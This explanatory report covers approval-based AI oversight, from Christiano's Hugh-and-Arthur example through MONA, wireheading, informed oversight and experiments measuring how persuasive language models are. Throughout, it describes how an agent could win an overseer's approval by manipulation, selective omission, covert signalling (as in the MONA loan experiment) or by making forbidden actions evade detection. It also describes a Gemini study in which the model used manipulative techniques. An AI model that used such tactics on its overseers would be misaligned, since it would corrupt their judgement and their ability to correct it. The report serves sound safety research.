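# How persuasive language models are, and what that means for oversight by human approval

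## What is oversight by approval, and where does persuasion enter it?

Oversight by approval is a family of proposals for keeping artificial intelligence (AI) safe by having a system take the actions that a human judge would endorse. The judge, called the overseer, may have assistants and decides which of the system's actions count as good. The idea took shape in the mid-2010s as an alternative to machines that pursue their own goals. It drew practical interest when language models arrived, because companies train these programs first to predict text and then to hold conversations, partly using human ratings.

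All such proposals need an overseer who can tell a good action from one that only looks good. This is harder when the agent is skilled at changing minds. Since 2023, researchers have run controlled experiments to measure how much language models can change what people think. Their results are some of the best available evidence on how well an overseer could resist such an agent.

### Hugh and Arthur

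Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), set out the idea in 2014 in *Approval directed agents*. In his example, a human named Hugh oversees an artificial agent named Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent that chooses this way is approval-directed.

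In the simplest version, Arthur uses a question-answering system to estimate the score from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give each possible action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself. Because the ratings are hypothetical, one Hugh can oversee many agents, and the imagined Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than the real one could, with help from assistants and powerful computers. He can also judge very small steps, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore before it chooses a move.

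Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so, as Christiano acknowledges, the weaker of the two limits how well Arthur can do. For example, Arthur won't make a brilliant chess move if Hugh would think it a blunder even after long study.

A goal-directed agent has no such limit. It picks whatever action leads to the outcome it pursues, whether or not anyone understands why the action works. If its designers specify the goal slightly wrong, a capable agent has a reason to hide the error, because the designers would fix it. By contrast, if Hugh, the overseer of the approval-directed agent Arthur, grows apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and Hugh notices and starts paying attention again. Christiano calls this failing gracefully. The one exception he allows is that the mistake could persist if Hugh approved of actions that concealed it. He has deliberate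 approval in mind, but an agent that is good at presenting its plans might obtain the same approval from Hugh without his knowing what he is endorsing.

Arthur's choices also depend on how Hugh assigns ratings, even if Arthur always takes the action with the highest expected rating. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur drives. Suppose instead that Hugh's ratings reflect the stakes, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for staying and −100 for a collapse (illustrative figures). Driving then has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so Arthur stays.

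Hugh may also rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and an agent that searches for the highest rating may choose that action. Christiano proposes making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that no part of the system searches for errors in Hugh's judgement. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent without goal-directed behaviour somewhere inside it.

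### Approval as a rule and approval as a training signal

Arthur consults a prediction of Hugh's rating when choosing what to do, whereas today's chatbots are shaped by ratings during training. Companies ask people to score or compare a model's replies, often train a second model (a reward model) to predict those scores, and then adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This is reinforcement learning (training by reward) from human feedback. When training ends, nothing inside the chatbot has to refer to anybody's approval. Christiano made a similar point about agents that a search process selects for approval. They may earn high ratings in the test cases without seeking approval in general, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but humans don't reliably try to have as many children as possible.

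Training reinforces whatever earned good ratings, deserved or not. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they probably want to hear, as an example of human ratings rewarding the wrong thing. Whether the same pressure teaches models to persuade their raters has to be tested by experiment.

The MONA work, done at Google DeepMind, is an attempt to bring the training signal closer to Christiano's rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, at step *i*, the action that maximizes the current reward plus all expected later ones:

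r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. An agent trained like this can profit from an early step that corrupts a later evaluation. MONA cuts the sum off after the current step and adds a term for approval, so the agent maximizes

r_I(i) + r_A(i)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. All of the agent's foresight now has to come through the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained in this way has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It does keep an incentive to control the current approval, and they spell out what that could involve: making a human rater think the action will turn out well.

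One of their experiments shows how much depends on the rater. A language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances in a kinder or harsher tone depending on nationality, and its decisions followed the tone. Under MONA, nationality had no effect. But when the researchers based approval on real outcomes, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, the hidden signalling returned. The experiment had only two steps and a small model, and they designed it to bring out this failure. Still, they conclude that approval should depend on whether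 a plan seems good to the overseer beforehand and not on what the plan goes on to cause. This means that if an overseer approves a bad plan because it sounds good, the plan's results cannot correct that approval.

Farquhar and colleagues also consider letting the agent explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it. The explanation could help an overseer who does not understand the agent's plan, but they warn that explanations can make it easier for a single bad action to earn a high reward.

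### Which Hugh does the rating

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Abram Demski, 2018) compares approval-directed agents with other designs on the problem of wireheading, in which an agent gets its reward by interfering with the source of the reward instead of doing the task. An agent that predicts its future reward and maximizes it has an incentive to tamper with the device that issues the reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading because it has a known fix, which is to evaluate plans with the device as it is now. A plan to rewire the device to give higher scores then gets a low score, because the current device doesn't reward rewiring.

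The hard problem arises when the reward comes from a person. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, retold the comparison with the two problems side by side. An agent that maximizes a human's evaluation will manipulate or deceive the human into giving a high one. An approval-directed agent applies the same fix as before and submits its plans to the human, Hugh, as he is now. Hugh gives a plan to brainwash him a low rating because he has not yet been brainwashed.

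Some invented ratings make the difference exact. Arthur can either behave normally or manipulate Hugh.

| Arthur's action | Rating from Hugh as he is now | Rating from Hugh after manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Behave normally | 0.5 | 0 |
| Manipulate Hugh | 0 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the rating it will later receive manipulates Hugh, because a changed Hugh would rate it 1 and an unchanged Hugh would rate it 0.5. An agent that has the present Hugh rate its plans behaves normally, because he rates normal behavior 0.5 and manipulation 0, as the middle column shows.

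An intermediate case arises if Arthur learns what "approval" means from examples and takes it to mean whatever rating someone eventually enters. If Arthur puts the probability that it will manipulate Hugh at *p*, the expected rating is 0.5 × (1 − *p*) for behaving normally and *p* for manipulating him. Manipulating has the higher expected rating whenever *p* is above one third, so a strong enough expectation of manipulating Hugh would lead Arthur to do it. One fix is to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not taken place.

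Demski noted that his comparison leaves open how to trust a learned model of human evaluation and how such an agent could compete with systems that plan ahead freely. Byrnes expands on both problems. No person could inspect the billions of plans an advanced system would consider, so a learned imitation of Hugh has to evaluate them instead, and its evaluations may differ from his. And if the system is trying to invent a technology Hugh has never heard of, an imitation of him can't identify which ideas are worth pursuing.

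Byrnes thinks human pride shows that the arrangement can work. Alex, for example, is proud of his honesty and would love the approval of a friend who values honesty, whom he admires. He could get it by tricking his friend into believing he is honest, but the plan repels him as soon as he thinks of it because he imagines his friend disapproving. Byrnes argues that people sometimes act from this kind of pride even when they are confident nobody will find out. But other motives can outweigh the pride, and he says he does not know whether the analogy can lead to a safe design.

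The analogy also has a gap that matters for persuasion. If the present Hugh judges plans, the agent gains nothing by changing him first. But a plan can still mislead the present Hugh, because his rating depends on how he understands the proposal. Approval-directed agents are safe only if he mostly understands their proposals correctly. We can call this assumption the upper-hand claim, which is that an overseer can keep judging an agent correctly even though the agent is optimized to win the overseer's approval. The case for it depends heavily on the help available to the overseer.

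### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

In this report, persuasion means communication that changes what someone believes, favours or does. The term is neutral and includes, for example, a doctor using good evidence to convince a patient to get vaccinated.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement instead of informing it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat it as a harmful subset of persuasion and contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the listener is free to scrutinize. They define deception as manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief, and treat coercion as separate because it removes options by force. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, defines manipulation slightly differently,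 as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

It is hard to tell manipulation from ordinary persuasion. For example, Arthur might propose new booking software for a hospital and list its real advantages, but leave out that it sometimes loses appointments. Everything he says is true, and whether this counts as manipulation depends on why he omitted the fact, which an observer may not be able to determine. The distinction hardly matters for oversight, because Hugh approves the wrong software either way. This is a reason to take experiments on ordinary, fact-based persuasion seriously as evidence about overseers, alongside studies of manipulation.

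A model's ability to persuade is also different from its tendency to do so. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured the two separately in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on public policy, investments or food supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then talked with the model, which had a hidden aim of shifting their opinion in one direction. In one condition the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive. A control group instead read cards that also favoured one side.

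In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not. A second language model counted the techniques, after the researchers had checked its performance against human annotations. Both versions shifted people's opinions more than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in how many people changed their minds, despite the gap in manipulative replies. Results differed on the other topics. On supplements, for example, only the version told to manipulate reversed more opinions than the cards. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so their data offer little evidence about why the topics differed. The 8.8% is also not quite the model's default rate, because the model still had a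 hidden aim to pursue.

### Measuring a change of mind

Most of the experiments on persuasion report a persuasive effect, which is the difference in average opinion, after the attempt, between the people targeted and a control group. Suppose researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, have one group talk with a model, and then ask everyone how strongly they support a policy, from 0 to 100. If the control group averages 50 and the group that talked with the model averages 60, the persuasive effect is 10 percentage points.

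The control group is needed because opinions can change without persuasion. If both groups had started at 48, the second group would have risen by 12 points, but 2 of those would have come from being asked again, the news, or chance. The measured effect also depends on the choice of control. A group that reads one-sided cards has already heard part of the case, so the model's group will usually differ less from it than from a group that heard nothing.

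An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved from 50 to 100 while the others didn't move. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, or moved further along their own side of it, and compare the odds with those in the control group. If 20 in 100 people cross over after reading cards and 30 in 100 after talking with a model, the odds are 20 to 80 and 30 to 70, and the second is about 1.7 times the first.

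Opinions about policy can't be scored as right or wrong, so a shift on an opinion scale doesn't show whether people moved closer to the truth. To find out, experimenters ask questions with known answers. They then measure the compliance rate, the share of cases in which the persuadee (the participant someone is trying to persuade) gives the answer the persuader argued for.

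## Why would an overseer be expected to judge a persuasive agent correctly?

Christiano explains in several texts why he expects Hugh to keep the upper hand, and the later explanations require more of Hugh than the first.

### Hugh's advantages

In *Approval directed agents*, most of Hugh's advantages as the overseer come from his ratings being hypothetical, because the designers can choose the conditions under which the imagined Hugh decides.

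One reason is that the imagined Hugh has time to check what he hears, whereas a sales pitch often works because the buyer can't check and has to decide quickly. But Christiano is wary of giving Hugh unlimited time, because very long reflection could change Hugh's priorities or even convince him that he lives in a simulation. Christiano is more comfortable with a prediction of what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. This keeps the imagined Hugh close to the real one, but it also limits how much he can check.

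Hugh's assistants can divide the checking, with one looking up Arthur's facts while another searches for objections. Christiano also lets Hugh use hindsight, which is risky because if Hugh rates an action after seeing its results, Arthur gains from producing results that look good to Hugh. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem when they based approval on outcomes.

Judging small steps also protects Hugh, because a persuader has fewer ways to sway him on whether to examine one more chess move than on whether to adopt a whole strategy. Christiano expects that if the imagined Hugh thinks in depth about billions of such steps, the resulting system will be much smarter than Hugh, which is the method's appeal. But he grants that an agent made up of approval-directed parts may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, in which case Hugh would have approved each step without being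 able to judge the whole.

Real inspections also have limited budgets. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* points out that developers will probably need to oversee many actions, so they have to set a budget for each one, such as a certain amount of human labour. That budget determines how subtle a problem they can catch. If an agent makes a million decisions a day and ten reviewers each work eight hours, the reviewers have about 0.3 seconds per decision. The hypothetical Hugh avoids this limit only to the extent that a program can predict his considered ratings without asking him.

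Designers can also strengthen Hugh over time. Arthur could advise him on how to define a better overseer, help him rate, or oversee a more powerful successor. Christiano expects this to work as long as each overseer approves of moving to a stronger one and can recognize a real improvement. But if Arthur recommends the next overseer, Hugh has to judge that recommendation like any other proposal, and a mistake would affect every later judgement.

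Christiano later developed the idea into a training scheme called iterated amplification. It starts with a human and an agent weak enough for the human to oversee. The human gets several copies of that agent as assistants, and the team, which should be more capable than any one copy, trains a stronger agent. Copies of the stronger agent replace the old assistants, and the cycle repeats. The scheme depends on the team staying more capable than the agent it is training.

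### A smarter overseer who can watch the agent think

The early essay doesn't require Hugh to be smarter than Arthur. Christiano treats Arthur's spare intelligence as merely wasted, but Arthur could also use it to find actions that Hugh rates highly without understanding.

In later writing on reward design, Christiano took this danger more seriously. He expected a powerful agent to find actions that exploit any flaw in how its overseer gives rewards. His main reason for hope was that the overseer could be smarter than the agent and have some information about how it was thinking.

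Seeing what the agent is thinking about helps an overseer decide what to check. Even a smart overseer would struggle to check every way a proposal could mislead him, and the agent needs only one that he misses. If he can see that the agent is thinking about how to word the section on costs, for example, he can concentrate on the costs.

The overseer also has to examine the agent's action without being compromised by it. Christiano's first line of defence is to hold back the action until the overseer has examined it, but he notes that this doesn't stop attacks the overseer fails to recognize, or attacks that do their damage when the overseer looks at them. A persuasive message can be both kinds of attack, since it works by being read and the reader may not notice anything wrong with it.

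One reader of Christiano's argument pointed out that an agent could attack the overseer's judgment without intending to. If a line of thought on an unrelated topic happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation and earns a high reward, training will strengthen it, and an overseer who watches the agent think will see no plan to deceive them. Another researcher replied that training changes an agent gradually, so the overseer could go back through earlier versions and retrain from a point before the problem appeared. This helps only if the overseer can recognize the problem.

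### Four conditions

Christiano doesn't set the upper-hand claim out as a list, but his reasons amount to four conditions:

1. The overseer is more capable than the agent, counting his time, computers and assistants.
2. He sees enough of the agent's reasoning to know where to look for trouble.
3. His ratings follow the merit of a proposal rather than its presentation.
4. Designers can strengthen him as fast as the agent improves.

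Oversight by approval depends on the overseer rating the agent's work on its merits. An overseer is more likely to do this if they are more capable than the agent and can see its reasoning, and strengthening the overseer is meant to keep the ratings accurate as agents improve. But a very capable overseer could still fail if good presentation sways their ratings. A less capable one could do well on questions where merit is easy to check, such as whether a key opens a lock. Experiments are needed to find out whether people overseeing today's language models meet these conditions.

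### When the agent knows one thing more

Even an overseer who is smarter than the agent overall may lack a fact or an argument that the agent has. Christiano calls the difficulty of judging such an agent the informed oversight problem. One of his examples is an agent that is supposed to produce original art. The overseer may be unable to tell an original painting from a copy without knowing which works the agent drew on. The overseer can check the record if the agent looked those works up, but there may be no readable record if the agent learned the details of a painting in training and stored them somewhere in its millions of parameters.

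*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives a formal version of this problem. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A, which produces an action *y* with a true value U(*y*). B decides the reward B(*y*) that A receives, and wants to set the rewards so that A does its best to make U high.

This works if B(*y*) is what jessicat calls an efficient estimate of U(*y*) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict any direction in which B is wrong. If E_A[U(*y*)] stands for A's own best estimate of the true value, the requirement is

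E_A[U(*y*)] = B(*y*) for every action *y*

When the equation holds for every action, the action with the highest reward is also the one A expects to be most valuable. If A knows something that makes an action worse than B believes, the equation fails for that action, and A may earn more by choosing it.

For example (the numbers are invented), suppose Hugh asks Arthur to recommend one of two suppliers. On the evidence available to him, Hugh would rate the first supplier 0.8 and the second 0.7. Arthur has learned that the first is about to go bankrupt, so its true value is 0.1. But Arthur's reward equals Hugh's rating, so he recommends the first. Hugh may be much better than Arthur at finance, and Arthur doesn't have to lie or argue well, only leave out the coming bankruptcy.

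Jessicat's own examples involve answers that are easy to produce and hard to check. In one, A solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submits only some of the squares. The answer is good if those squares belong to some complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions don't contain A's squares, so B can't tell whether A's answer is good. In another, B wants pictures of cats without hidden messages, but can't detect the messages and so has to give every picture the same score.

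In the Sudoku case, A can prove that its answer is good by showing the whole solution, and B can reward it for doing so. A has no such short proof that a cat picture is good. It could easily prove that a picture is bad by revealing the message, but it has no reason to. A commenter on Arbital's copy of *Informed oversight* adds that real decisions usually have many arguments on both sides, and asks how an overseer can get an agent to reveal the arguments against its own proposal. One idea is to reward the agent for useful information, but if it also chooses the action, it may choose whichever one gives it the most to report.

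Hugh can check every reason Arthur gives for the hospital's new booking software, but only Arthur knows about the lost appointments. If Hugh asks for a longer explanation, he may hear more true reasons in favour and still not learn about the lost appointments. An overseer faces the same difficulty with a persuasive agent.

Hugh could refuse any proposal he doesn't fully understand, but he would lose a lot by doing so. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a podcast interview, Christiano imagines an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. Christiano has also pointed out that the line between understood and mysterious actions isn't clear,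 since the overseer understands some consequences of almost any action but not others.

Letting B see A's thinking as well as its action would be the most direct remedy, because B could then use all the information A has. Jessicat is wary of this because B would have to understand something about how A's mind works, and would prefer a solution that didn't depend on that.

Christiano later proposed that the overseer should know everything the agent knows that bears on whether an action is good, which is a stronger requirement than being smarter in general. If such an overseer rates one action above another, nothing the agent knows could give us a reason to trust its judgement over the overseer's. Such an overseer is hard to build, because training on large amounts of data can teach an agent regularities that nobody has written down, and Christiano doesn't think it obvious that an overseer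 studying the same data would find all of them.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* describes a partial remedy. If the overseer has a method that occasionally detects a forbidden action, he can set the penalty in inverse proportion to the detection rate. Suppose a forbidden action earns a reward of 1 if undetected, and the overseer catches it 1% of the time. With a penalty of 100, the expected reward is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so the agent does better to avoid it.

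The proposal depends on knowing the chance of detection. If the agent gets better at making forbidden actions look innocent and the chance falls to 0.1%, the same penalty gives an expected reward of 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.9, and cheating is again worthwhile for the agent. The method also has to catch bad actions more often than it wrongly flags good ones. Otherwise the penalty reduces the expected reward for honest work just as much.

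### The best-rated of 100 proposals

Persuasion can also make an overseer's choices worse without any single hidden fact. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose Arthur has 100 proposals and puts forward the one that Hugh would rate highest. Hugh's rating of each proposal equals its true value plus an error:

rating = true value + error

The true values and Hugh's errors both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are unrelated to the true values. The largest of 100 draws from this distribution is about 2.5 on average, so if Hugh made no errors, the winning proposal would be worth about 2.5.

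When Hugh makes errors, each rating is the sum of two unrelated quantities, the proposal's true value and his error. The squares of their spreads add, so the ratings have a spread of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The winner's average rating is about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5. True value contributes half of the squared spread, so on average it accounts for half of the winner's rating, and the winner is worth about 1.8. The other half is error, because a proposal is more likely to come first if Hugh overrates it.

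If Arthur's persuasive presentation doubles the spread of the errors to 2, the spread of the ratings becomes √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, and the winner's rating rises to about 5.6. True value now accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the ratings, so the winner is worth a fifth of its rating, or about 1.1. Hugh's rating of the chosen proposal has risen by more than half, and its value has fallen by more than a third.

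| Spread of Hugh's errors | Average rating of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 0.6 |

The proposals are equally good in every row, and only the errors change. Picking the top rating selects for large errors in a proposal's favour as well as for merit. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about using AI agents to do alignment research, describes the same mechanism. It argues that optimization concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

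Hugh might notice that winning proposals tend to disappoint him and learn to discount his ratings. With an error spread of 2, dividing each rating by 5 would give him an accurate estimate of what the winner is worth. But the proposals would stay in the same order, so he would still choose the same one, and he would need smaller errors to choose better.

AI assistants could provide additional ratings. If four assistants each rate the proposals with an error spread of 2, and their errors are unrelated, the average of their ratings has an error spread of 1. The winner's value goes back up from 1.1 to 1.8. Averaging helps less if the same presentation misleads all four in similar ways. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two assistants' errors, the winner is worth only about 1.3. AI assistants may be especially prone to correlated errors, since *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*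 warns that shared training data and shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can make AI outputs more correlated than human ones.

In all of these cases Hugh still does better than he would by picking at random, because his errors don't depend on how good a proposal is. A skilled persuader might raise his ratings of bad proposals more, since good ones already look good without a flattering description. Suppose the errors have a spread of 2 and a correlation of −0.5 with true value, meaning that Hugh tends to overrate the worse proposals. He then rates the winner about 4.3, but its average true value is 0, the same as a random proposal's. With a stronger negative correlation, he would do better to pick at random.

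## Are models better than ordinary people at changing opinions?

Overseers already deal with persuasive people. Managers listen to staff who want money for their projects, and judges listen to lawyers. If a language model were no better than an ordinary person at changing minds, Hugh could probably handle Arthur with the habits people already use on each other. Researchers therefore began by comparing models with ordinary people. In experiments up to early 2025, the two groups were usually about equally persuasive, but the result depended a lot on how the researchers set up the comparison.

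### How the set-up shapes the result

Researchers can show people a single written message or let them talk with the persuader. Single messages are easy to standardize, because thousands of people can read the same text, but in a conversation the persuader can answer objections and drop an argument that isn't working. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, cite earlier research that often finds extended conversations especially persuasive, and suspect that studies of single messages underestimate models. But conversation may not help a model much. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had models, but no human persuaders, argue about controversial political issues in the United States. Neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly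 more persuasive than one generic message.

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinion of a policy before and after trying to persuade them, or by asking how persuasive a message seems, which is quicker. But people are bad at telling which messages will work. Chen and colleagues note that the two measures are rarely correlated, and they criticize OpenAI for rating the political persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly on how persuasive its messages seemed to raters. Opinions of the policy are the more relevant measure for oversight, because Hugh rates Arthur's proposals rather than his writing.

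Ratings can also vary by topic. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, readers rated messages about the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. They found GPT-4's messages more persuasive than human ones on side effects, stigma and what other people do, but less persuasive on practical matters such as how convenient the vaccination is.

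The people a model is compared with need a reason to try. Someone who earns the same fee for a lazy argument as for a good one may well write a lazy one, and outperforming that person is weak evidence that a model is more persuasive than people. To avoid this, researchers can offer a bonus for success or use material that campaigners made for real audiences. As a result, "human" in these studies can mean a survey worker, a foreign propagandist or a teacher on video.

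Finally, researchers decide whether to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Hugh knows that Arthur is one, so experiments that hide this could mislead us about overseers if people discount what machines tell them. Chen and colleagues tested this with a chatbot that introduced itself to some people as an AI assistant and to others as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso. The two versions' average effects on opinions differed by at most a few hundredths of a point on a five-point scale, so knowing about the machine gave people no protection in that experiment.

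### Written messages

Early experiments with written messages used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, predecessors of the models behind today's chatbots. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them, run with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. In the first, about a ban on smoking in public places, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words. Fifty people who favoured the ban wrote messages from the same instructions, and the researchers promised them $100 for the most persuasive one. Each participant then read one message, by a person or the model, or a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing.

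On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's messages raised support for the ban by 3.6 points more than the neutral text did, and the human messages by 3.4 points more. In the second experiment, about a ban on assault weapons, the effects were 1.8 points for the model and 2.4 for the humans. Neither difference between the model and the humans was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced it. The third experiment covered four other policies and included no human messages.

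These results don't show that models and people were equally persuasive. In the smoking experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the gap (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) ran from 1.6 points in favour of the human writers to 2.1 points in favour of the model. Since the human messages had an effect of 3.4 points, the model could have been about half as persuasive as people or about 60% more persuasive. When effects are this small, a thousand participants are too few to show which was more persuasive.

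The researchers also had other people each read five of the model's messages and pick the one they thought would work best. The messages they picked raised support for the smoking ban by 5.0 points and for the weapons ban by 2.4. Across both experiments, the picked messages raised support by 0.9 points more than unselected ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. An agent that searches for outputs Hugh will approve selects in a similar way, but from many more candidates, and it may predict what works on him better than these people predicted what would work on strangers.

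In the weapons experiment, 94% of those who read the model's messages thought a person had written them. Readers still thought that whoever wrote the model's messages was better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers, who seemed more distinctive and told more stories. Bai and colleagues suggest that people and models may persuade in different ways, though they caution that their analysis can't establish what caused the shifts in opinion. They also expected that experts might do better than their human writers, who were amateurs.

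Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared GPT-3 with foreign propagandists, a harder standard. They had the model write articles on the same themes as real propaganda, then measured how far American readers agreed with the propaganda's claims. The model's articles were highly persuasive, but they matched the originals only when a person had improved the instructions, picked the best results, or both.

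Karinshak and colleagues (2023) compared pro-vaccination messages written by GPT-3 with messages written by people. Readers significantly preferred GPT-3's messages, according to the review of earlier work in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). But the study measured how effective the messages seemed, so we can't tell whether GPT-3's messages changed more minds.

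In 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a comparison of several model generations with human writers. Durmus and colleagues measured opinions rather than ratings. Participants said how much they supported a claim, such as that college athletes should not receive salaries, then read an argument by a person or a model and answered again.

Chen and colleagues see two problems with the design. People who read human arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once, so the two kinds of argument had different audiences. The analysis also compared arguments across claims rather than within each claim. If a model's arguments happened to be about claims on which people change their minds easily, the model would look more persuasive than it was. These problems make the comparison weak evidence about whether models match people.

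### Conversations

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 online debates with 900 Americans between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant was given a topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a side to argue, whatever their own view. They debated either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

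The researchers compared the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent. GPT-4 with personal data raised these odds by 81% over a human opponent without data (confidence interval 26% to 161%). Ignoring ties, this means the model with personal data was more persuasive than a person about 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it, though they had only a few minutes to read and use it.

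Only the version of GPT-4 with personal data was clearly ahead of people, but the experiment was too small to show that it differed from the version without the data. Salvi and colleagues at first reported that the version with the data significantly outperformed the other, but they had made a calculation error. In a correction from September 2026, they estimate that the data raised the odds by 49%, with an interval from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. Researchers have since tested personalization in a much larger experiment with 19 models.

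Two features of the debates limit what we can learn from them about overseers. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants on average moved towards the side they had been told to argue, perhaps because people tend to convince themselves when they make a case. Nobody assigns Hugh a side to argue, so he might be easier to persuade. GPT-4 was also told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the human debaters wrote more than it did. Longer replies might have changed the result.

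About three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognized it as an AI. Participants who believed their opponent was an AI, rightly or wrongly, agreed with it more than those who believed it was human. People may find it easier to concede a point to a machine, or they may have guessed that their opponent was a machine because it argued well.

Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with material from political campaigns. In December 2024, they recruited 5,198 people for an experiment on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Others watched a three-minute video, chosen because it had worked well in earlier research, in which a teacher explained why he supported the policy. A control group watched an unrelated video. Support rose by 0.36 points on a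 five-point scale among people who talked with the chatbot and by 0.35 among those who watched the teacher. Five weeks later, the effects were still 0.21 points for the chatbot and 0.20 for the teacher. Overseers may therefore still hold a view weeks after an agent talked them into it.

In March 2025, the researchers switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to the 30- to 60-second advertisements that campaigns normally use. They recruited 5,267 people and covered three issues: college fees for immigrants, transgender people's use of restrooms, and the minimum wage, where the aim was to turn people against an increase. Across all three, the share of people on the persuader's side rose by almost the same amount with the chatbot as with the advertisements. On the full five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly better.

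But the results varied by issue. The chatbot persuaded 2.6 percentage points more people than the advertisement on the minimum wage, 1.4 points more on immigration, and 3.6 points fewer on restrooms. Only the restroom gap was larger than chance would easily explain. The three gaps nearly cancel out when averaged.

A video can't reply to a viewer, so the comparison doesn't show how the chatbot would have done against a person in conversation. The chatbot was limited too. In the first experiment, it was instructed to keep each reply to 60 words or fewer and to write at the level of a 13- or 14-year-old. In the second, it typically wrote only about 280 words per conversation.

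The researchers also estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter a chatbot won over, against $100 for video advertising, but few people want to talk to a political chatbot. When they advertised one through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered a $1 payment, 8,253 users saw the advertisement and only 73 conversations went beyond a single message from the user. Hugh lacks this protection because his job is to read whatever Arthur submits, so experiments that make people sit through the argument are closer to his situation than to a voter's.

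*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing models before a judge who hears both sides. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 formal Oxford-style debates. Five people who didn't know the debaters' identities rated each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. A debater with an even chance in every debate would usually win between 40 and 60 out of 100, so the experiment can't rule out a modest advantage for either side.

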